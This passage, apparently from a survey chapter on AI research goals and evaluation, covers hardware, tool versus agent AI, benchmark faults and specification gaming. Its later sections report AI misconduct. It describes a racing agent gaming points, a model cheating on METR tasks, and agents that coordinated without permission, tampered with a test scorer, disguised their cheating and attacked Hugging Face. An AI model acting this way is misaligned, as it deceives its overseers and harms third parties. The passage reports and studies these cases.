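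The interface also matters. In hand and brain, another of Hamade and colleagues' games, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player decides how to move it. The tree program is the same in both games, but here its partner sees only a word such as "knight" or "rook". The program scored 60 per cent, its best result. Its choices led its partner to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have picked alone, but it made up for this by creating difficulties for the other team. A developer who checked only the team's score would have thought the program was improving its partner's moves.

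Aims first shape a general-purpose system in the decision to spend a large sum on a model that can do many kinds of task. They shape it again later, in decisions about further training, the interface and which tests a new version must pass.

### Hardware that favours some ideas

Researchers can only build what their computers can run. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that an idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the methods that deep learning uses by the end of the 1980s, but their computers were poorly suited to running them. A neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run at the same time, while an ordinary processor works through its instructions in order and waits for data to arrive from memory.

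Companies developed graphics processors (GPUs) for video games and animation, and in the 2000s researchers found that they were also good at the arithmetic of neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, which are well suited to logic and if-then rules but awkward for writing neural networks. Hooker suspects this is partly why programs based on explicit rules, which include many models of human thinking, stayed popular for so long.

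The GPU story is good evidence because AI researchers' aims had almost nothing to do with why GPUs existed. If researchers' wishes had been enough, neural networks would have taken off when people first wanted them to. But much larger collections of labelled pictures appeared in the same period, so GPUs don't fully explain the success. Hardware had a lot to do with when neural networks succeeded, but there would have been no idea to revive if everyone had worked only on what the existing hardware suited.

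Hooker's argument also complicates Rich Sutton's claim that general methods win because they can use more computation. Cheaper computation helps only methods that run well on the cheap hardware. Hooker's example is the capsule network, which was meant to handle rotated objects and the relations between an object's parts better than ordinary image networks do. It runs reasonably well on an ordinary processor but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, since chips made for them could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion.

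Aims can influence hardware too. Hooker mentions that companies paid for special chess machines, at a time when specialised hardware rarely made sense, because beating a human champion brought prestige. Google designed its AI chips for neural networks, and AlphaZero's designers then used 5,000 of them to generate games. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write programs for chips that are not yet widely available, partly to create a market for them. Researchers at a company that makes its own chips can follow that advice more easily than researchers in a psychology department.

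### Tools and agents

Customers may have more influence than either researchers or chips. If customers pay more for systems that act unaided, companies will have a reason to build them, even when their researchers would rather build systems that help people. This argument comes partly from a dispute about safety.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donating to the institute. The institute was trying to prevent a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has many definitions, but it roughly means a system at least as capable as people across most intellectual work. Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The driver can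 follow that route, change the settings or ignore the suggestion.

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the user that action, with its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Since the calculation is the same, a programmer can get a tool by leaving out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought almost all existing software already worked as a tool or easily could.

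Karnofsky expected several objections. One was that a system might have to act in the world to collect the data it needed, and he answered that it could recommend collecting the data and explain why. Another was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the sensible response was security measures to stop them. This is a fair answer to the institute, but it doesn't show that tools would survive competition from agents.

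Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", which highlights that the system would still make plans. A plan for running a company is much harder to check than a driving route, which a driver can judge at a glance. Having to approve a plan may do little to protect someone who cannot check it.

The best-known statement of the economic objection is Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern's first main point was that a business that lets its system act will beat one that has a person approve every step, because the person is slow and expensive. The second was that agents will also be better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, which possibilities to explore and when to stop will learn more from the same amount of computation than one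 that can't. AlphaZero illustrates the second point. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its network steered the search towards the moves worth examining. It also produced its own training games. However, AlphaZero made all these choices inside a game, and a program can decide where to search without being authorized to take actions in the world, such as spending money.

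Gwern also used chess as an example of machines displacing people. In the early days of "advanced" or "centaur" chess, a person and an engine played as a team, with the engine checking tactics and the person supplying strategy. As engines improved, the person had less to add. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, finds evidence that engines both replaced human skills and made some of them more useful, and it warns against treating centaur chess as simply a success or a failure. Even if Gwern is right about chess, few customers have a single goal that is as exactly defined as winning a chess game.

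Language models have since blurred Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. A model trained on text only writes, which sounds like a tool. But the same model becomes an agent when another program carries out the commands it writes, reports each result back and prompts it for the next one. This supports Karnofsky's view that the difference can lie in a small part of the software, but it weakens his hope, because any customer can add that part in an afternoon.

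Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a third picture in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He started from how companies develop AI, as a growing collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One of those jobs could be to develop new services. The collection as a whole could then learn to do almost anything without any single system having broad, long-term goals. Agents would still exist, but as services with a set task and budget.

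Drexler's proposal is easier to reconcile with competition than Karnofsky's, since a company can automate each job completely without building one system that runs everything. Gwern's first point applies when work has to pass between services. A manager who has to handle those transfers will be tempted to buy one system that does it all. Whether customers do so depends on how well separate services work together, which neither Gwern nor Drexler could measure when they wrote.

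### What laboratories say and what they sell

A laboratory's products can differ from its stated mission. OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company's mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this definition with press reports of a private agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Yet OpenAI became famous for ChatGPT, an assistant that responds when a person asks it something, though it has since added agents that carry out longer tasks.

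Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in 2025, announced nearly the opposite preference. It said it wanted to build systems that work with people, instead of concentrating only on fully autonomous ones. Its first product, Tinker, is a service that lets developers fine-tune open language models. Customers decide what to train the models for, and nothing prevents them from using the service to replace people.

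Ilya Sutskever, another former OpenAI researcher, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company announced that its only product would be a safe form of superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, so that short-term commercial pressure could not distract it.

These statements are weak evidence of what the founders want, because they also serve to attract staff and investors. The products are not much better evidence. A company that plans to automate most work may sell an assistant first because its systems are not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised, and because conversations with customers bring in money and information. Inferring its aim from its current product would be like concluding from Licklider's essay that he never expected machines to surpass people.

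We can learn more about demand from how customers use a product. Anthropic's index of how people use its model Claude sorts conversations into two groups. In automation, the person hands over a task and takes the result, perhaps after passing back an error message. In augmentation, the person works on the task with Claude, learns something from it or asks it to check work. In November 2025, 52 per cent of conversations in Anthropic's own app were augmentation and 45 per cent were automation. Automation had been slightly ahead three months earlier, so people using the app were not moving steadily towards handing over their work.

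Business customers who connect Claude to their own software use it very differently. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, 77 per cent of their use was automation. Much of the difference follows from how the two groups reach the model, because a company connects a model to its software mainly when it wants a program to send the requests. The figure therefore doesn't prove that paying customers want systems that act unaided. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the uses, and Claude could not see what happened afterwards, so a request for a finished letter counts as automation even if the person then spends an hour rewriting it.

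The figures fit the idea that one model can serve opposite purposes depending on its interface. They fit Gwern's prediction less well, since half of the people who could have handed over their whole task chose to stay involved. Some may have stayed involved only because Claude was not good enough to trust, in which case the share who do so should fall as models improve.

### Artificial general intelligence as a goal

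Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the natural goal of the whole field, as many do. They describe six "traps" that make it hard to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

Their simplest point is that researchers do not agree on what AGI means. One may have in mind a system that learns any task as quickly as a person, while another may define it by a company's annual profits. Because they use the same name, they can miss that they are working towards different things. A vague goal also leads to bad experiments. If nobody has said what would count as "understanding" or "generality", a team can run its experiment first and decide afterwards what it showed. And a definition based on economic value involves a judgement about which work matters, though researchers often present it as technical.

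Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend Hooker's argument from methods to goals. In what they call the "goal lottery", a goal wins because of luck or incentives, not because anyone has shown that it should. They give the pursuit of record benchmark scores as an example, and they doubt that better benchmarks will help. François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles partly to encourage new approaches to general intelligence, but in their view the puzzles became another benchmark on which companies chase record scores, with even more publicity.

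They also object to putting off decisions because a system is supposed to be general. A developer building a tool for nurses has to find out what nurses need, but one building a system for everything can postpone asking its intended users what they need, and may never do it. The cost of enormous models also keeps most universities out of the discussion.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the goal of AGI with many specific goals, chosen with more people involved. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". This suggestion is less convincing than their case for having many goals, because it is no more specific than AGI and every company that pursues AGI already claims to share it.

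Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also present the opposing view, that researchers should respond to bad definitions of AGI by writing better ones. Their main example is a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who defined levels of AGI by analogy with the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Morris and colleagues rated how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers, and treated how much independence people give it as a separate question. A very capable system could therefore still be used as a tool, so a researcher can aim at AGI without aiming to replace anyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work reduces some of the problems, and that they cannot rule out a definition that avoids them all. But they argue that people want AGI as a goal mainly because it promises one big vision for the field, which conflicts with having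 many goals, and that the term is now too closely associated with hype for a careful definition to fix.

Defenders of AGI can also point out that general models have helped research with other aims. Centaur would have been much harder to build without Llama, which Meta did not develop for psychologists. On the other side, Maia-3's designers got better predictions than GPT-3.5 by working on one narrow question. The dispute matters most for how the field divides its money. A university group can study small specialised models whatever the largest companies say their goal is, but if it thinks that goal is wrong, it can't train a rival to their models.

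### How to separate aims from money and hardware

In chess, researchers can hold almost everything except their aims constant. Monroe and colleagues used the same network design for both of their models, so the models play differently mainly because they learned from different games, which the researchers chose to suit their aims. Nobody has done this on a large scale for general-purpose systems. Such an experiment would give several teams the same language model, budget and chips, and ask one to raise benchmark scores, another to match human behaviour and another to improve what users can do. If the resulting systems performed about equally on all three tests, aims would matter less than their supporters think. Even large differences would not show that such teams could raise the money themselves.

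Hooker says the difficulty with hardware is that we can't rerun history with different chips. But researchers could try to remove a particular idea's disadvantage. For example, they could write software or design a chip that runs capsule networks as efficiently as ordinary ones, then compare the two again. If capsule networks still lost, that would mean hardware had not been the main problem. The result would be less clear if they won, because the extra work might also have improved the idea.

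The effect of money should be visible when a laboratory's funding changes suddenly. If a laboratory devoted to collaboration began to earn most of its income from customers who want full automation, and its research then moved toward automation under the same leaders, money would explain the change better than aims would. A company such as Safe Superintelligence is also a useful case, because it has investors but set out to have no customers for a long time. But its investors have their own aims, and people who want to build a particular kind of system look for funders who want it too, so a simple comparison of laboratories would mix up the effects of money and aims.

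Companies could answer the question about customers most directly by offering the same model at the same price to randomly chosen groups of businesses. One group would get a version that proposes each step, and another would get a version that carries out the whole task. The companies could then see which version businesses keep paying for after a year. The trial would have to include work in which mistakes are expensive and slow to appear, since customers who haven't yet discovered them will tend to prefer the version that saves more time.

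## What each community's tests can and cannot show

The three hospital teams would each judge the same program by a different test, and people often take a good result on one test as evidence that the program would do well on the others.

### Six ways to evaluate AI

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) sorts more than 125 papers that evaluate AI systems into six traditions.

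| Tradition | Question | Usual method | Typical evaluators | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarking | Which system performs best? | Average score on a standard set of tasks | AI researchers | 72 (57%) |
| Exploratory | Is a particular guess about the system's behaviour right? | A few tasks designed to rule out other explanations | AI researchers and psychologists | 18 (14%) |
| Construct-oriented | What underlying ability explains the results? | Controlled tasks and a statistical model | Cognitive scientists | 15 (12%) |
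| Safety "evals" | Can the system do harm? | People or programs try to provoke bad behaviour | Researchers and companies that deploy AI | 13 (10%) |
| Verification | Will the system stay within safe limits? | Worst-case tests and formal proofs | Control engineers | 10 (7.9%) |
| Real-world impact | What changes when people use the system? | Trials with users | Social scientists | 4 (3.2%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a few papers belong to two traditions. Benchmarking, which grew out of the common task method, is the usual test in task-performance research. Researchers who study human-like cognition mostly use exploratory tests and constructs. A construct is an ability or trait, such as reasoning, that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Human-assistive research needs trials with users, which are the rarest kind of test in the table.

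These figures describe the papers Burden and colleagues chose, not the whole field. They looked for variety, favoured the last five years and acknowledge that benchmarking may be overrepresented. They also left out studies of how people react to AI systems, which excludes much human-computer interaction research. Experiments on people working with AI are more common than the table suggests, since Vaccaro and colleagues found more than a hundred.

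The traditions also use some of the same words differently. A regulator may ask for a "capability evaluation" to find out whether a system is safe to release, while a business may want one to find out whether the system can take over a task.

### Coding benchmarks with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from an older benchmark. Each comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a fix. It succeeds if the new code passes tests it can't see, which the project's programmers wrote when they fixed the bug.

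By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138.

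Most of the flaws were tests that rejected correct fixes. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report did not mention, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Another report described one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which were all hard. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score about 84 per cent, only slightly above the record at the time.

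A model can pass a faulty problem if it has seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the report did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

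OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's problems are broken. A review with AI agents found 200 faulty problems among the 731 public ones, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

The best model had meanwhile passed 80.3 per cent of SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 problems. Only 531 problems were sound by the lower count of faults, so the model must have passed at least 56 faulty ones. Some faulty problems had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. Faults can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so adding a fixed amount would not correct for them.

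OpenAI has an interest in how people judge these benchmarks, because the benchmarks rank its models against its rivals'. But OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified itself, and it published examples that outsiders can check.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

People can disagree about what a benchmark score means even when every answer has been graded accurately. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of François Chollet's puzzle tests, is meant to measure progress towards general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

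The benchmark consists of simple games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out what winning means and then do it, over several levels that combine earlier lessons. The score for each level is:

S = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI system took. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25 per cent and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. A cap slightly above 100 per cent limits the effect of a lucky shortcut. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the total and the first a fifteenth.

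When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best general-purpose model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The main difference was the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record when it grew too long. Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, depending on how much it was set to reason, but was at least 96.7 per cent at every setting with the Provider Adapter.

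OpenAI had complained about this in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

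In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he would accept this if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

Astra's lower score, 62.7 per cent, is better for comparing models from different companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widespread comparison, which the site had also printed, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8. Astra's higher score is closer to what a customer can get from it. The conditions for that score were arguably also closer to those for the human players,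 who could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier.

The human baseline also needs careful interpretation, because for each level it counts only the people who completed that level. ARC Prize states that humans can solve every game, but it accepted any game that at least two of ten testers finished. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so on these games it did better than a typical successful player and outperformed the average tester by an even wider margin.

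*ARC-AGI-3* describes the intended challenge of its games as reasoning, not perception, but the games may test both. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as a table of numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, and 6 when it also had a description of the objects and could run code. People need about 10. This suggests that some low scores came from failing to perceive the board. But Banwait ran each version only once, on one easy level.

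In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one, though it received the game in the same format both times. ARC Prize concluded from this that the format was not what held the model back. That does not quite follow, since a harness can also help a model to interpret what it receives. In another game, the model scored 0 per cent with and without the same harness.

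High scores may also come from practice on similar games. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, scored 30.2 per cent, almost four times the previous record. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The creator of Witness thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, but his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

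ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It points out that the games, unlike most situations outside them, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Giving machines tests made for people

A psychological test relies on facts about the people who take it. When an examiner reads out digits and asks someone to repeat them backwards, the score reflects how much the person can hold in mind. A language model receives the digits as text that remains in its input while it answers, so a perfect score would not show that it has a large working memory in the human sense.

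Tests also rely on the fact that some abilities go together in people. A law student who passes a difficult written exam can probably also follow a conversation with a client, so the exam does not have to test that. In a machine, the two abilities may be only weakly related, so researchers have to establish again what the score predicts for a machine.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe. In a common test, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and a child has to say what someone who has read only the label will expect to find. Young children typically answer "popcorn", so a correct answer is good evidence that a child can separate another person's belief from the facts. Language models began to pass such tests too, but their training data included many descriptions of the tests, which led to an argument about what the models' correct answers showed.

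Tomer Ullman, one of the researchers who had called for machines that learn like people, made small changes to the stories. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he made the bag transparent, so anyone could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would believe the bag held chocolate. A child who had passed the original test would be unlikely to make this mistake.

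Michal Kosinski tried to meet the objection with a stricter test in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). He wrote 40 new tasks and added versions in which the character was not mistaken. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions correctly. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies. This rules out the simplest tricks but, as with Centaur, matching human scores does not show that the model reaches its answers the way people do. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, but the same problem applies to newer models, whose training data also includes the papers about the test.

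One alternative is to find constructs in the machines' own results. Researchers can give many systems many tasks and use factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tasks on which the same systems tend to do well. They don't have to assume that a machine's abilities divide up as a person's do, but the groups depend on which systems and tasks they include. Burden and colleagues say the main advantage of constructs is that they are useful outside the test, because a good measure of an ability should predict results on new tasks. Testing those predictions is also the best way to check the measure.

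### Medical advice and laboratory work

A trial with users avoids some of these difficulties because it measures the result that matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group, which could use any source they would normally use at home.

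On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent, which was no better than the control group. The conversations showed that people did worse than the models because they left out important symptoms and often failed to pick the right possibility when a model offered several. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted these failures.

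The participants were only imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully. But the study is a good warning for the third hospital team, because a model that could answer correctly in nearly every case still did not help the people using it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison in a laboratory, testing whether language models would help untrained people do the kind of work needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

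Only four people in one group and five in the other finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. The group with the models had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial gives no sign that these models turned novices into capable virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

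### Programming with AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. Its report, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), covers 246 tasks from projects the programmers knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and they took 19 per cent longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent, so a company that relied on their impressions would have wrongly concluded that AI made them faster.

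METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true time saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do unaided, so the comparison may have left out the tasks on which AI helps most.

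Saving time on a task does not necessarily produce more useful software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) summarises work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. One likely reason is that people still have to decide what to build, check the code and persuade others to use it. New software may also need more time to attract users.

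### Results that arrive late

Developers can reply that all these trials tested old systems. Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, and METR's first trial used tools from early 2025. Much stronger models had appeared by autumn 2026. Burden and colleagues also point out that trials in general take longer than the interval between new systems, while a developer can run a benchmark on the day a model is ready.

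The reply is fair for METR's first result, since the estimate moved in AI's favour when the tools improved. It has less force against the medical study, where the models already identified the relevant condition 95 per cent of the time, so more medical knowledge could add little. A newer model might still do better by asking about missing symptoms, but researchers would have to test that with patients. They could shorten the delay by keeping the same scenarios and procedures ready and repeating the trial with each new model. This would also show whether users achieve more when benchmark scores rise.

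Safety research has also tended to lag behind AI research as a whole. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020), in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, searched a large archive for documents from 1970 to 2017 that mentioned various AI techniques and kinds of system, then repeated the search among papers that also mentioned safety. Work on representing knowledge and reasoning with it peaked in the mid-1980s in AI research as a whole, but in the early 1990s in safety papers. Software agents became prominent in the late 1990s and peaked in safety research in the early 2000s. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues put the typical delay at about five years and concluded that safety researchers reacted to popular techniques and neglected the rest.

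The delay is only a rough estimate. The search matched words in titles, abstracts and other catalogue information, so a paper on the "reliability" of a planning program could count as safety research, while a safety paper that used unusual terms would be missed. Of about 11,000 research papers in the archive, only about 1,500 concerned safety, and these were spread over almost five decades. The search also found no connection between reinforcement learning and safe exploration, which surprised the researchers, who suggested that the archive might lack the places where such work appears.

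The data end before the rise of language models, so the delay may have changed since. Burden and colleagues cite a study from 2022, the year ChatGPT launched, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers from language models.

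## What risks come from pursuing task performance?

If the first hospital team scores its program by the share of patients with the rare disease that it identifies, a program that answers "disease" for everyone gets a perfect score. The hospital then has to test hundreds of healthy people unnecessarily.

Specification gaming means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Researchers call it reward hacking when it happens in reinforcement learning.

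### A proxy that works until the search improves

Call the outcome that the designer wants U and the measurable stand-in, or proxy, R. In a group of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease. R is the share of those 10 that the program flags. The hospital also cares about needless tests, so suppose it values each case found at 50 points and each needless test at minus 1:

U = 50 × (sick patients flagged) − (healthy patients flagged)

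| Program | Sick flagged | Healthy flagged | R | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7 | 23 | 70% | 327 |
| Less cautious | 9 | 91 | 90% | 359 |
| Flags everyone | 10 | 990 | 100% | −490 |

R and U both rise from the first program to the second, so a team that had tried only those two would think its reward function was working. A more thorough search also finds the third program, which has the highest reward but is worse than having no program at all. The better search exposes a flaw that was already in the reward function.

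The team can fix this by subtracting points when the program flags healthy patients, but that removes only the flaw the team has noticed. If the program later becomes an agent that also orders tests, it can stop ordering them for patients it has cleared. The cases it missed are then never recorded, so its score improves.

Stronger optimisation can raise a proxy measure while the intended result gets worse. Alexander Pan and colleagues found this across four domains in a 2022 paper cited in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Reward models trained on human ratings have the same weakness.

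### The boat that circled for points

In the best-known example, from ten years ago, OpenAI was training agents on video games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how a boat-racing agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

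Rewards along the way are useful because an agent that starts by moving at random may never reach the finish, so a reward given only there would teach it nothing. But Google DeepMind (2020) points out that such rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward. One remedy is to reward progress and penalise losing it. If the boat earned a point for each metre towards the finish and lost a point for each metre back, driving in a full circle would earn it nothing.

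OpenAI suggested other remedies. The agent could imitate human players, people could rate its attempts, or it could learn from many similar games what racing games usually reward. OpenAI warned that with the last method, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as a minor error even where the stakes were higher.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

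Specification gaming now also makes it hard to measure what systems can do. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

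| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They can differ so much because each treats cheating differently. Suppose a model tries ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if the tester leaves those tasks out, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon by the first method, but within it by the other two.

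None of these ways of scoring cheating attempts is right. Counting them as failures underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR therefore relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results and had the right to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

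### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during testing. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI had asked the models to solve a hacking challenge as part of its checks before release.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026) says that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, communicated without permission to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

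The investigators read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted answers to particular tasks, or access to shared computers and accounts.

The agents already had a general way to cheat. They wrongly believed that the scorer would reject an answer if it detected cheating, so they worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate. A designer who adds a check for cheating should therefore expect a capable agent to try to get past it to score well.

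An agent's written reasons may not fully explain why it acted. Nearly all the data came from a single week, and most of the activity came from an unreleased model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent. The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The cause of the behaviour remains uncertain, and The Decoder reported that METR later called for investigations into whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

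### Better rewards, monitoring and tests

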